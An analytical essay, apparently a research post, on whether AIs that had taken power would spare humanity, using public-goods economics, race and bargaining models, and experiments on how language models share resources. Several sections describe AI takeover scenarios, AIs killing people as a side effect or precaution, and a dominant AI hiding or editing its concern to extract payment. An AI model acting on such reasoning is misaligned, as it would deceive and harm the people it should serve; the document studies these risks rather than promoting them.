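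If any one of several AIs could protect humanity alone, the number that care matters much less than whether at least one does. Suppose that each of five AIs has a 30% chance of caring enough to do so. If their chances are independent, the chance that none of them cares enough is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one protects humanity about 83% of the time. If they all care or all don't, that falls to 30%, the same as with a single AI, even though an average of 1.5 of the five AIs care in both cases.

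The truth could lie between these two cases. If the five were equally likely to share their concern or to be independent, somebody would pay about 57% of the time.

Shared concern is probably closer to the truth, for two reasons. One is that the AIs' training is similar, as mentioned earlier, so whatever leaves a slight kindness in one model is likely to leave it in others. Many of the AIs in power might even be copies of one model or its descendants. The other is that a figure like 30% mostly measures doubt about general questions, such as whether training on human writing leaves any concern for people, and whether that concern survives when an AI becomes much more capable and reflects on its goals. The answers might be much the same for every AI built in roughly the same way, so a forecaster who is 30% confident that a kind of AI would care should not treat five AIs of that kind as five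 separate chances.

AIs could differ in how much they care about humanity for several reasons. Companies write different instructions about character, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, could leave different habits in models trained on different work. A preference as weak as one part in a billion might also depend on accidents of training whose effects developers would not notice. Even if all the AIs cared somewhat, some could care far more than others, and the AI with the highest product of concern and resources would then pay. Developers might see such differences in how generously current models behave in experiments, but nobody has shown that this behaviour predicts what a model would do with real power.

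Sharing concern also changes the case for dividing power. Suppose AIs hold 100 units in total, and any AI that cares has α = 0.001.

| How AIs hold 100 units | Chance that any AI pays | Spent on humans if one does | Average spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI has everything | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Five equal AIs, independent concern | 83% | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| Five equal AIs, shared concern | 30% | 0.02 | 0.006 |

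With independent concern, dividing power makes humans more likely to get something, but they get less when they do. If 0.02 is far more than bare survival takes, that is a good trade for anyone who mainly wants humans to survive. With shared concern, dividing power reduces the amount humans get without making them more likely to get anything.

Shared concern also affects what each AI expects of the others. An AI that knew its rivals had been trained similarly could take its own concern as evidence of theirs. It would then have more reason to give little and leave the rest to them, as B did when p was 0.9. If all of them did care, and the last to choose knew it was the last, humans would lose nothing. But if the AI had overestimated how alike they were, it might be leaving the rest to AIs that had no interest in giving.

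### How long a lead lasts

If concern varies little between AIs, the one with the most resources pays, so it matters whether the same AI stays ahead. The lead in capability has shifted between current AI companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead when it came out in 2023, but models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each led on prominent benchmarks since then.

This is weak evidence about AIs that had taken power. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, and the top-scoring model may control no resources. The lead also changes partly because companies release models at different times, and each model looks best just after its release. Rivals can catch up because they buy chips from the same suppliers, hire each other's researchers and read the same published work. An AI with real power might be able to cut its rivals off from all of these, or take what they had.

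Even without interference, a small difference in growth rate adds up over time. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and one doubles its resources every 11 months and the other every 12. After ten years, the faster one has nearly twice as much, and after thirty years, more than six times as much. Frequent changes of lead in the early years would not rule out lasting dominance later.

An AI that protects humans would not stop just because another AI overtook it. Suppose the first AI has 50 units and α = 0.001, and an AI with no concern for humans grows from 40 units to 60. The first AI goes on spending 0.05 on protection as long as it keeps its 50 units. If the new leader cared as much as the first AI, it would take over the spending and humans would get 0.06. Protection falls only if the first AI loses resources, which might happen if the new leader took them.

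If Greenblatt is right that nearly all the resources AIs would give up for human survival would be given up at the start, the AI that leads then matters much more for who gives them up than the one that leads a century later.

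## When protecting humans means restraint by the largest AI

In the private provision model, AIs buy protection for humans. If one AI won't pay for a shelter, another can, and the people inside are equally safe. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is the industrial growth of the powerful AIs themselves. A rapidly growing AI protects people mainly by slowing down, and no other AI can do that for it.

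### Why spending can't replace restraint

The largest AI has 50 units of resources and nine smaller AIs have about 5.56 each, all with α = 0.001. If protection depends on spending and the largest AI stops caring, the other nine begin to contribute and humans keep about a tenth of their protection. In a second case, the danger is waste heat. Each AI runs as much industry on Earth as it has resources, and people can survive up to 20 units in total. If the largest AI runs all 50 of its units, everyone dies, even if the other nine shut down all of theirs.

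If the largest AI cares and shuts down, the nine still have to cut their combined 50 units to 20, but none of them is big enough to kill everyone alone. If they keep growing, though, each will have about 22 units after two doublings, enough to pass the limit alone, as the largest AI could before them.

Greenblatt similarly expected that if several AIs held some power and only some of them wanted to expand fast, the expansion would happen anyway unless the AIs coordinated or the others fought the expanders. Humans then need restraint from every AI that could kill them by expanding, whereas one generous AI is enough to provide a shelter.

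This changes the value of having several AIs whose concern for humans is independent. Suppose again that each AI has a 30% chance of caring enough to do its part. The table shows how likely humans are to be safe if one AI can protect them using its own resources, and if every AI has to hold back.

| AIs in power | One payer is enough | Every AI must hold back |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 30% | 30% |
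| Five AIs, shared concern | 30% | 30% |
| Five AIs, independent concern | 83% | 0.2% |

Differences between the five AIs help humans in the middle column, because at least one AI will probably care about them, but are disastrous in the right-hand column, because at least one almost certainly won't.

Holding back to protect humans takes more from a large AI than from a small one, because the large AI has more to delay. With proportional concern, the amount an AI would give up for humans also grows with its resources. If holding back loses an AI 1% of everything it would otherwise have, an AI with proportional concern holds back if it would give up at least 1% for humans, whether it has 5 units or 50. With fixed concern, a large AI is less likely to hold back. If every AI values human survival at 0.3 units, one with 5.56 units holds back because it loses only about 0.06, while one with 50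 units expands because holding back would lose it 0.5.

The other AIs could still build shelters or move people off the planet while the largest AI went on expanding, but this would take far more resources than a short delay. In one online discussion, Greenblatt said that AIs in an all-out race might have to build enormous shelters, and that an AI with only a millionth or a billionth of its motivation directed at kindness might not devote enough resources to build them. Shelters on Earth would also last only until the largest AI expanded onto the land under them.

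### Indifference and hostility

An indifferent AI kills people only because they are in the way. It contributes nothing to protecting them, but it has no reason to undo what other AIs contribute, and it will change its plans in exchange for anything worth more than what it loses by doing so. An AI that wants people dead has something like negative concern. It will spend resources to destroy the protections other AIs have built, which may take far less than building them did, and it has to be compensated for giving up its wish as well as for the delay.

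Greenblatt put the chance that such a wish would kill many people at 8%. Humans are prominent in AI training, so an AI might end up with odd preferences about them. He thought this unlikely to matter much, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably not endorse a preference so specific to the people alive now. He also mentioned that an AI might threaten to harm people to get something from others who care about them, or might take payment to carry out somebody else's threat, and he expected the results to be worse than death.

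One of Greenblatt's readers asked why only kind motives should count, if tiny motives count at all. An AI might slightly want to cure cancer, save the ecosystem or make the Earth beautiful, and might do so in a way that killed everyone. Greenblatt answered that keeping humans alive takes very little, even for an AI that destroys the Earth for some other purpose. His answer works for preferences about the planet, but not if the AI's odd preference is about people themselves.

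An indifferent AI could also kill people as a precaution. Another reader argued that extinction would benefit almost any misaligned AI not strong enough to ignore humanity. On this view, people are likely to survive a takeover only if a single AI gets so far ahead that it can easily leave them alone. Greenblatt was less sure, because mass killing provokes a response and an AI can often do better by building up its power gradually. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he cited of a race to superintelligence, killing people at the end made almost no difference to the AI's chances. He also asked how much more an AI would gain by killing 90% of people than by killing 30%. The two disagree about how dangerous people would be to a moderately strong AI, but on either argument an AI with a commanding lead would have little to fear from them.

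### What a pause costs in a race

The estimate that sparing humanity would use up less than a billionth of all reachable resources assumes that the AIs lose only time. If an AI without rivals starts a month late, it can still reach nearly all of the galaxies it wanted. An AI with a rival also falls behind that rival, and may never catch up.

Suppose that two AIs of equal size each double in size every T months, and one of them pauses for a month while the other keeps growing. The one that paused then has

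2^(−1/T)

of its rival's size. If T is 12, that is 94%, and if T is 1, it is 50%. Since both then grow at the same rate, the gap never closes. If they eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to their sizes, the AI that paused loses 2.9% of what it would have had when T is 12, and a third when T is 1. Even the smaller loss is about 29 million times as large as a billionth.

An AI loses less by pausing if its rival is weaker. The table shows what share of its eventual resources an AI gives up by pausing for a month, for different starting shares of the total.

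| Doubling time | AI with 50% | AI with 90% | AI with 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 3 months | 11.5% | 2.5% | 0.26% |
| 1 month | 33% | 9% | 1% |

An AI that would give up a thousandth of its resources for humans would pause if it had 99% of the total and its resources doubled every year, but not if they doubled every month. If it had an equal rival, it would pause alone only if their doubling time was longer than about 29 years. An AI that would give up only a billionth would not pause in any of the cases in the table.

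Greenblatt made this exception for AIs in an industrial race, and only if they fail to coordinate. That condition matters because if both AIs pause, they stay level and each loses only the month.

Two AIs that care slightly about humans would both prefer a joint pause to a race that killed everyone. But if their doubling time is a year and one pauses, the other can gain 2.9% by racing, which is worth more to it than human survival. If one races, the other can't save anyone by pausing alone. So each races whatever the other does, like the five households that each left the lamps to the others. If human survival were worth 5% of its resources to each AI, each would pause if it was sure the other would, but would still race if it expected the other to race.

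An agreement to pause would be easier to police than many others, because factories large enough to heat the planet are hard to hide. The AIs might also agree to limit industry on Earth and keep growing elsewhere, which would mean giving up less. A dominant AI might not need an agreement, since it could force its rivals to pause as well. Greenblatt was fairly optimistic that AIs would learn to coordinate before their industry began to boil the oceans.

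### Would competition remove slight concern?

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre worried about how competition would change AIs' preferences. He argued that there will probably be a great many AI systems, and that they will build new ones. Some will care about humans a bit more than others, and some will be more careful about what they build. They will compete for resources, and those best at seizing them and at making successors with the same skill will become more common. After many generations, AIs would have whatever values had been most successful in the early competition, and Tyre saw no reason why concern for humans would be among them.

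Tyre thinks slight concern can save humanity only if the early AIs have some of it and AIs learn to coordinate before many generations have passed. They might coordinate by handing decisions to computer code that they have all checked, or by merging their goals into a single compromise. Tyre would be "moderately surprised" if superintelligent AIs never managed it, because exhausting shared resources in a race is such an obvious waste. He also describes two ways concern might last without coordination. Very patient AIs might first do whatever secured the most resources and act on their other values much later, or one AI might get so far ahead that it had no competitors.

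Paul Christiano has argued that selection against tiny amounts of kindness would be close to zero. Arithmetic supports this if kindness means spending resources on humans. Suppose a line of AIs spends a millionth of its resources this way in every generation and otherwise grows as fast as its rivals. After 1,000 generations, it has 99.9% as much as a line that spent nothing on humans. If it spends a thousandth, it has only 37% as much.

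Restraint sets an AI back much more in a race. If AIs double in size every year, one that pauses for a month ends up 6% smaller than a rival that started at the same size and didn't pause, and ten such pauses leave it 44% smaller. But an AI with only slight concern for humans wouldn't pause under those conditions, so selection would have little to act on, and its concern could survive the race without saving anybody. Competition may therefore affect humans more by changing how AIs behave at the critical moment than by changing their values over many generations.

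Selection also acts more on what AIs do than on why they do it. Greenblatt replied to Tyre that an AI could care slightly about humans, see that it needed power to help them, and compete as hard as an AI that wanted only power. He accepted that if the pressure never eased, every surviving AI would have to behave like one that wanted only power. Someone else in the thread objected that an AI chasing long-run power might lose to one that was better at surviving in the short run. They added that natural selection made humans nice because people who could live in tribes did better. Training might do something similar to AIs. But people in a tribe needed each other, while AIs with all the power would not need humans, so this argument supports cooperation among AIs more than concern for humans.

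Coordination might even reduce concern for humans. Another commenter suggested that, without it, some AIs would probably keep small leftover values that nobody had bothered to remove, whereas AIs that merged their goals might remove them deliberately. If selection against a tiny motive is negligible, so is selection to preserve it. When one AI designs the next, a value with a billionth of the total weight could disappear through a copying error that neither had any reason to notice.

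AIs would probably still try to grow after the competition ended. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, describes an argument for this that doesn't depend on selection. Resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so one can expect an advanced AI to seek them even if it never had to compete. A sole survivor with no concern for humans would therefore still expand, with nobody to stop it.

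### Paying the largest AI to hold back

If the smaller AIs can't hold back in the dominant AI's place, they may be able to pay it to hold back. Suppose holding back costs the dominant AI, A, 0.12 units. As before, human survival is worth 0.09 to A and 0.05 to B. A would lose 0.03 by sparing humans without payment, so it needs more than 0.03, and B will pay up to 0.05. If B pays 0.04, each gains 0.01 and humans survive. The total gain is the same as when the two AIs split the cost of a shelter, but this arrangement depends entirely on A's decision.

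This deal is possible mainly because A itself cares about humans. If A were indifferent, it would need 0.12 in compensation, more than twice what B would give. Three AIs like B could provide that much by giving 0.04 each, but only if all three took part. With a fourth, each could hope that the other three would contribute, so compensating A would itself be a public good that each of them valued. If A wanted people dead and would give up 0.04 for that, the compensation needed would rise to 0.16.

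B could offer A far less in exchange for restraint if A had no serious rival and holding back meant giving up only a billionth of everything. But A could then probably take by force whatever the smaller AIs offered, so B would have to offer something A can't seize, such as future work or knowledge that B could destroy.

They also need a way to trust each other. A could take the payment and then expand anyway, so B would prefer to pay in instalments. But A gives up nearly everything in the first months, and would be reluctant to rely on payments that B could stop once people were safe. Paying AIs not to harm humans might also lead an AI that had no plans to harm anyone to start making them.

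### Pretending not to care

Payments also give the dominant AI a reason to hide its concern for humans. Suppose A loses only 0.08 by holding back. A values human survival at 0.09, so it would hold back without payment and gain 0.01. But if A convinces B that it values human survival at only 0.04, B will pay slightly more than 0.04 to make up the difference, and A will gain about 0.05.

B might suspect that A is bluffing and cares enough to spare the humans without payment. Such an A loses nothing by bluffing, because it will spare them even if B refuses. Let p be the probability that B assigns to a bluff. Paying 0.04 leaves B with a guaranteed gain of 0.01. Refusing gives B 0.05 if A is bluffing and nothing if A isn't, so B refuses whenever p is above 20%. If p is 50%, B refuses, and half the time A was telling the truth and humans die. In that case, their survival was worth 0.09 to the two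 AIs together and would have cost only 0.08.

An AI that could edit its own values might go further and actually reduce its concern to 0.04 before bargaining, then let B inspect the result. B would have to contribute, because humanity would end if it refused. A would gain by its original values, but humans would then depend on an AI that cared less about them. An AI could protect itself by committing in advance to ignore such edits, if it could convince other AIs of that commitment.

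Outside buyers would avoid some of these problems because the dominant AI would have no power over them. Greenblatt thought it was about 75% likely that trade with aliens or acausal bargains would give AIs reason to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. His estimate depends on the AIs caring about such bargains and on nobody offering more for some other outcome.

One reader doubted that such buyers would want people to live freely. Some might want a well-run zoo, and others an untouched copy in storage. An AI that didn't yet know who was buying might scan everyone and store the scans, because it could later rebuild whatever the buyer wanted. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would regard as nearly as bad as death. Even so, trade doesn't guarantee people the lives they want, because a buyer pays for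 the outcome it likes, whereas an AI that cared about people might ask them what they wanted.

### An AI that lives off human work

Both concern and payment would be unnecessary if a dominant AI profited from keeping humans alive. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, worked out when that might happen. He imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips, gives human welfare no weight, and needs zinc, which humans own. A 2025 post under the same title on the economics blog Marginal Revolution welcomed the paper as the kind of serious model that people who predict doom from AI had failed to supply.

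The idea comes from Mancur Olson, who also described privileged groups. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares "roving bandits", who steal what they can and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who takes over a territory and taxes it. Roving bandits destroy people's incentive to produce. The stationary bandit has what Olson called an encompassing interest, because he loses income whenever his subjects produce less. If his position is secure, he will leave them enough to keep working and will even pay for order and other public goods that make them more productive. He resembles a member of a privileged group who provides a public good alone, but he doesn't need to care about anyone.

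In Thompson's model, the AI can take S in the first period and then get only s in each later one, because people who have lost everything produce less. Or it can tax them and get T every period. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. The AI values income in the next period at δ times the same income now, where δ is between 0 and 1 and a higher δ means more patience. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI prefers to tax if

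δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Thompson leaves these amounts as symbols. For example, if S is 100, T is 20 and s is 5, the condition holds when δ is at least 0.84. When δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 200 and stealing 145. When δ is 0.8, taxing is worth 100 and stealing 120.

Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would probably be patient, because it can make backups of itself and most of its existence lies in the future. But a long future gives an AI reason to be patient only if it expects to keep its position. Olson observed that an autocrat who expects to lose power soon does better to confiscate any asset that would yield less in tax during his rule than it is worth today. An AI that expects a faster-growing rival to overtake it has the same incentive. The race that puts a restrained AI at a disadvantage would also make it less inclined to tax rather than confiscate.

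Thompson also considers rival AIs, which help people in his model. If people can move to another AI's territory, an AI that takes everything loses its workforce to a competitor, so it takes less. He calls this a "market for theft". But his AIs compete for people who produce something they want. In an industrial race, people are mainly in the way, and fleeing to another AI would not help if both were heating the same planet.

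The model also requires that humans be worth taxing. Thompson argues that they could be, even if the AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. The AI might gain more by using its computing power to design nanomachines or starships than to make zinc, so it would benefit from leaving the zinc to humans. But this argument assumes that the humans are already there and use nothing the AI could use better. Humans need land, food and a habitable planet. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI could put machines on the same land and get 40 per period instead of 5. Then it would gain more from taking everything than from taxing, however patient it was, because the machines would bring in 40 per period and the humans only 20. A more patient AI would have even more reason to replace them.

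Greenblatt's readers argued about a similar question when discussing coups. One said that people who seize power usually avoid mass killing because they want subjects to rule, a motive that would not apply to an AI. Greenblatt replied that rulers whose wealth comes mainly from minerals need very few citizens, yet coups are still surprisingly bloodless. Another reader thought such rulers feared sanctions that would stop them selling the minerals. If that explains their restraint, it gives little reason to expect the same from an AI with effectively all power, because the AI would not depend on trade.

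Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't punish the AI, can't leave, and face an impatient AI. That follows from his model as long as the AI wants what humans make. But if machines can make it more cheaply, the worst outcome can happen even with a perfectly patient AI.

His last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from humans. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves no surplus to steal. A sufficiently patient AI would then pay them in advance to produce more. Smaller AIs could sell future work to a dominant AI in the same way. An AI too impatient to pay in advance would ignore the humans, who would go on living at subsistence level. An AI expanding fast enough to boil the oceans could also ignore humans, but they would die.

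The paper briefly discusses an AI that supplies all its own needs and harms people only as a side effect, which is close to the danger in Greenblatt's estimates. Thompson suggests that people could bribe it if they could define and enforce the terms at low cost, and that greater harm would give them more reason to raise the money. But an AI that needs nothing from humans has little reason to accept anything they could offer.

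Even when the logic works, the AI need not keep everyone alive. It would keep the people whose output was worth more than their upkeep. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, in which a patient owner feeds and educates his workers and provides them with medical care because doing so is profitable.

Human work could still lead an AI with slight concern for people to spare them. If A loses 0.12 by holding back and gains 0.04 from human output, its net loss is 0.08. Human survival is worth 0.09 to A, so it spares people even if B gives it nothing in return. But AIs would need human workers most while they had few robots and factories, and they would have plenty of both by the time their industry was large enough to threaten the oceans.

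## Experiments with people and with language models

The calculations so far assume that an AI works out what it would gain by contributing and acts on the answer. People often behave differently when economists put them in that position, and so do some language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.

Most of the experiments use a public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and chooses how many to put in a shared account. Every token in the account pays something to each member of the group, including those who gave nothing. A contributed token usually earns the group more than one token in total but returns less than one to the giver, so a player who cares only about their own earnings gives nothing.

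### When one player gains by giving alone

In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2007) created privileged groups by raising one member's return. At the University of Amsterdam, 81 participants played in groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds, and each player received 20 tokens per round. In ordinary groups, a token in the shared account paid 0.5 to every member. In privileged groups, it paid 1.5 to one randomly chosen strong member and 0.5 to each of the two weak members, and everybody knew this. The strong member earned most by giving all 20 tokens, whatever the others did, while the weak members earned most by giving nothing.

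In some groups, players could also fine each other after seeing what everyone had given. Each token a player spent on fines took three tokens from the target. The table compares average contributions with what players would have given if they cared only about their own earnings.

| Average contribution per round | Prediction | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong member of a privileged group (out of 20) | 20 | 17.03 | 18.43 |
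| Each weak member of a privileged group (out of 20) | 0 | 4.50 | 9.32 |
| Each member of an ordinary group (out of 20) | 0 | 4.21 | 15.73 |
| Whole privileged group (out of 60) | 20 | 26.04 | 37.08 |
| Whole ordinary group (out of 60) | 0 | 12.63 | 47.19 |

Without fines, the strong members gave 85% of what the theory predicts. The weak members gave more than predicted and about as much as players in ordinary groups, so having a partner who would give anyway did not make them less generous. The weak members gave less as the rounds went on. By the last round, the average privileged group gave 20.37 tokens, almost exactly what it would give if the strong member gave everything and the others gave nothing.

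It is harder to explain why the strong members kept three tokens. Giving everything would have earned them and the group the most, and kept them furthest ahead of the others. But they gave less after rounds in which the weak members had given little, so they seem to have held back as a protest, although they lost half a token for each one they kept. In the last round, when a protest could no longer influence anyone, they gave much more.

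An AI with the same habit would protect people less to show its displeasure with the free riders. A 15% cut would probably not kill anyone if bare survival takes as little as Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano estimate. It would matter more if the AI's concern were barely strong enough to keep people alive.

Fines raised contributions in both kinds of group, but much more in the ordinary ones. Ordinary groups reached the maximum of 60 tokens in 35.5% of rounds, and privileged groups in 6.7%. The gap between their averages was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that privileged groups lose their advantage when fines are possible, but not that they do worse than ordinary ones.

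Part of the reason is how the players used the fines. Weak members fined the strong member early in the game, apparently just for being strong, and did not fine the strong member less for giving more than the other weak member. The strong members' fines depended little on how much each weak member gave, except that they fined less when everyone gave everything. Weak members who gave nothing and were fined then raised their contributions only about half as much as similar players in ordinary groups.

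Reuben and Riedl had expected something like this from theories of fairness. A weak member who contributes more falls further behind the strong one, and the strong member's contributions can look like self-interest. Going by the averages in the table, a strong member earned about 42 tokens per round without fines and a weak member about 28.5, so the weak members had some reason to feel they owed nothing.

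Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2009), in *Leading with(out) Sacrifice*, compared two teams in which one member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the others. Contributing was always that member's best choice in one team but a sacrifice in the other. The rest of the team was more inclined to cooperate when it was a sacrifice.

If AIs shared this attitude, they would be least helpful in a privileged group, where the largest contributor gains by its own values even if it pays alone. In the earlier example, A values human survival at 0.09 and B values it at 0.05. B would be less inclined to help at a cost of 0.06, when A gains by paying alone, than at 0.12, when A would lose by it. That would be quite good for humans, since they need B's help to survive only at the higher cost. At 0.06 they would lose only whatever B might have added to their living conditions.

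Reuben and Riedl also point out that too little giving is mainly a problem when contributions add up or when the smallest one decides the result. In theory, a privileged group should largely avoid the problem when the largest single contribution decides the result. Humanity's bare survival is closer to that case if one AI can provide it alone.

### When one player is richer

The strong members in Amsterdam had the same number of tokens as everyone else but got more from the shared account. In the terms used for AIs, they differed in concern but not in resources. Other experiments gave players different incomes and the same return from the public good.

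Chan, Mestelman and colleagues (1996), in *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions*, tested the prediction of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian that a group provides more of a public good as its incomes become more unequal. The groups behaved as the model predicted, but low-income players gave more than it predicted and high-income players gave less.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment with groups of four in which transfers left total contributions unchanged. The experimenters unexpectedly moved income between members, sometimes making incomes more equal and sometimes less, and compared the results with groups whose incomes stayed the same. Players who became poorer did not cut their contributions as much as theory predicts, and players who became richer did not raise theirs as much. Poor players gave more than predicted, while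 rich players gave about the predicted amount or slightly less.

These two mistakes can cancel out. In the earlier example of two AIs with 60 and 50 units, which contribute 23.33 and 13.33, suppose 5 units move from the first to the second and each changes its contribution by 3 instead of 5. They then contribute 20.33 and 16.33, and the total is still 36.67. But the first AI now keeps 34.67 units and the second 38.67, although in theory both should keep 36.67. So the experiment supports neutrality for what humans would receive, but not for what each contributor keeps.

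Rouaix, Figuières and Willinger (2012), in *The trade-off between welfare and equality in a public good experiment*, found that welfare rose when they made equal players unequal, because the rich players increased their giving by more than the poor players reduced theirs. De Meza and colleagues had predicted this.

Reuben and Riedl list six studies of unequal incomes. Two found that inequality lowered cooperation, two found that it raised cooperation, and two found no difference. Buckley and Croson (2006) tested theories in which people dislike inequality or care about others' welfare. Those theories generally predict that poorer players will give less than richer ones, in absolute terms or as a share of income, but the experiment found the opposite.

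Poor players may give generously because people compare the share of income they give with the share others give. Chan, Godby and colleagues, in *Equity theory and the voluntary provision of public goods*, suggest that people may feel distress if they contribute a larger or smaller share of their income than others do on average, and act to avoid it. If the AI with 50 units and the nine with about 5.56 each all spent the same share of their resources on humans, say a thousandth, humans would get 0.1 units, twice what the model predicts. But the same feeling could hurt humans if most AIs were indifferent, because the one AI that cared would feel pressure to give as little as the rest.

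People's reluctance to cut their giving when others give more could also help. Suppose the nine smaller AIs each gave what they would have given alone, about 0.05 units between them. In the model, the largest AI would then cut its contribution almost to nothing, and humans would still get about 0.05. If it cut back only half as much as the model predicts, humans would get about 0.075. Real donors seem closer to the second case, since private giving fell little when governments spent more on charitable activities.

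For people, the model predicts group totals better than it predicts who contributes. The rich and the strong contribute most of the total, but a smaller share than the model predicts, and the poor and the weak rarely contribute nothing. Gächter and colleagues also found a less extreme division than predicted when two people took turns. If AIs behaved like these players, the most powerful AI would still matter most, but losing it would not leave people entirely dependent on AIs that had never contributed before.

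### How language models play

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven AI agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Only one group let its members reward or punish each other. Contributions to each group's account grew by 60%, and the group's members shared the total equally. If all seven joined the same group, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Members of the group with sanctions each received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewards and punishments.

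Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The agents saw past contributions and earnings but could not talk to each other. Their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation. The researchers did not prompt them to cooperate or to earn as much as possible.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Contributions of 15 or more |
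|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 53% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 30% | 66% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 0% | 11% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 7% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51% | 44% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69% | 24% |

The first four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Each ordinary model contributed more on average than any reasoning model. People playing a similar game in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, which only Llama matched.

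The evidence that reasoning makes models free ride is weaker than this ranking suggests. With o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, although the highest setting also produced far more free riding than the other two. At medium reasoning, o3-mini never gave 5 tokens or less and mostly gave about 10, regardless of what happened in the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game five times for most models, but only once for o1-preview and once for o3-mini at high reasoning, because of the expense. The clearest case of free riding is therefore o1-mini, whose contributions collapsed over time. It kept free riding when they changed the rules and the wording, though they tested these changes only on o1-mini and Llama. Another 2025 study, by Li and Shirado, also found reduced cooperation among reasoning models, according to *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior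 in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026).

In the group without sanctions, o1-mini's explanation was that giving nothing earned it the most. Agents whose contributions collapsed cited equilibrium strategies 32 percentage points more often than cooperative agents did, and free riding 28 points more often. Cooperative agents used arguments about the common good far more often. Another language model sorted these explanations into categories, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

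An agent that reasons like o1-mini is the kind of player Olson's theory assumes. In this game, every player lost by giving. If o1-mini had been the strong member of a group in Amsterdam, the same reasoning would have led it to give all 20 tokens rather than hold some back in protest. So free riding by reasoning models is a bad sign mainly for groups in which no member would provide the good alone. In a privileged group of such agents, the strong member could still provide the whole good.

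The models also differed from people in how they enforced cooperation. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model used fewer punishments than rewards, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubted whether the models understood deterrence. But a habit of rewarding others could help AIs fund human survival together, because the mutual subsidies that Varian proposed are rewards for contributing. Punishment could be wasteful. With high reasoning, o3-mini agents averaged 36.95 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

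Potter and colleagues studied how cooperation depends on how similar the players are. They paired 23 openly available models in every combination, including each model with itself, for 276 pairs. In their public goods game, two agents started with $100 each and played five rounds. The shared pot grew by 30% each round and the two split it equally, so an agent got back 65 cents of each dollar it contributed. After each round, each agent saw the other's choice and reasoning.

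They measured similarity by comparing two models' internal patterns as the models read the same text. Across four games of cooperation, more similar pairs did better, even after they allowed for differences in the models' size and performance. This is a correlation, and the games require several different skills. In one game, a player guesses a secret word from the other's hint, and similarity helps for reasons that have little to do with generosity.

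AIs that came from similar training might therefore find it easier to share the burden of protecting humans, which would partly offset the risk that they all lack concern for humans. But similarity could be a handicap when one volunteer is enough, because two copies of a model in identical positions would have no basis for deciding which of them should volunteer.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three agents choose in each of ten rounds whether to contribute 10 units or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and split the result three ways. At 2.9, a contributor got back 9.67 of its 10 units, a loss of only 0.33. With a multiplier above 3, every player would have gained by contributing alone. Across this game and a two-player one, cooperation depended on the incentives and on whether the agents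 played in English or Vietnamese, and it tended to break down towards the end. Language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, which makes it hard to treat any one score as a measure of how a model generally behaves.

In all three studies, every agent had the same budget and the same return from contributing, and no agent gained by contributing alone. The studies show how models behave when contributing is a sacrifice for everyone. Because the agents were equal, the studies could not test whether a poorer model would leave the contributing to a richer one, or whether the richer one would accept that.

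### Giving to somebody outside the group

In a public goods game, the players themselves receive the benefit. If AIs protected humans, the benefit would go to people outside the group, and each AI would gain only by getting an outcome it wanted. A model might cooperate well with its fellow players and care nothing about anyone else, while an AI that refuses to share with its rivals could still want people to live.

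The Dictator Game is closer to humanity's situation. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this choice to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with 100 units of money. It gave away 46.4% on average, while people give about 28%. The model gave 49.1% when the prompt described the decision-maker as generous, and 22.1% when only that word was changed to selfish.

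If we take the model's gift literally as a stand-alone amount, its concern for a stranger, α, would be 0.464, which is 464 times the 0.001 used in most of the examples here. Even the selfish version would have far more concern than human survival seems to require.

That reading is hard to believe. People give strangers roughly 28% of the money in this game, but few give away that share of their salary, so the game overstates generosity even when people play for real money. The model also gives up nothing, because it has no use for the money it keeps, whereas participants in Amsterdam took home about €13.76 each for an hour's play. The Dictator Game is famous, and the model's training data probably includes many descriptions of people splitting the money equally. Its gift may reflect which answers are common in that data more than what it would do with resources it could use.

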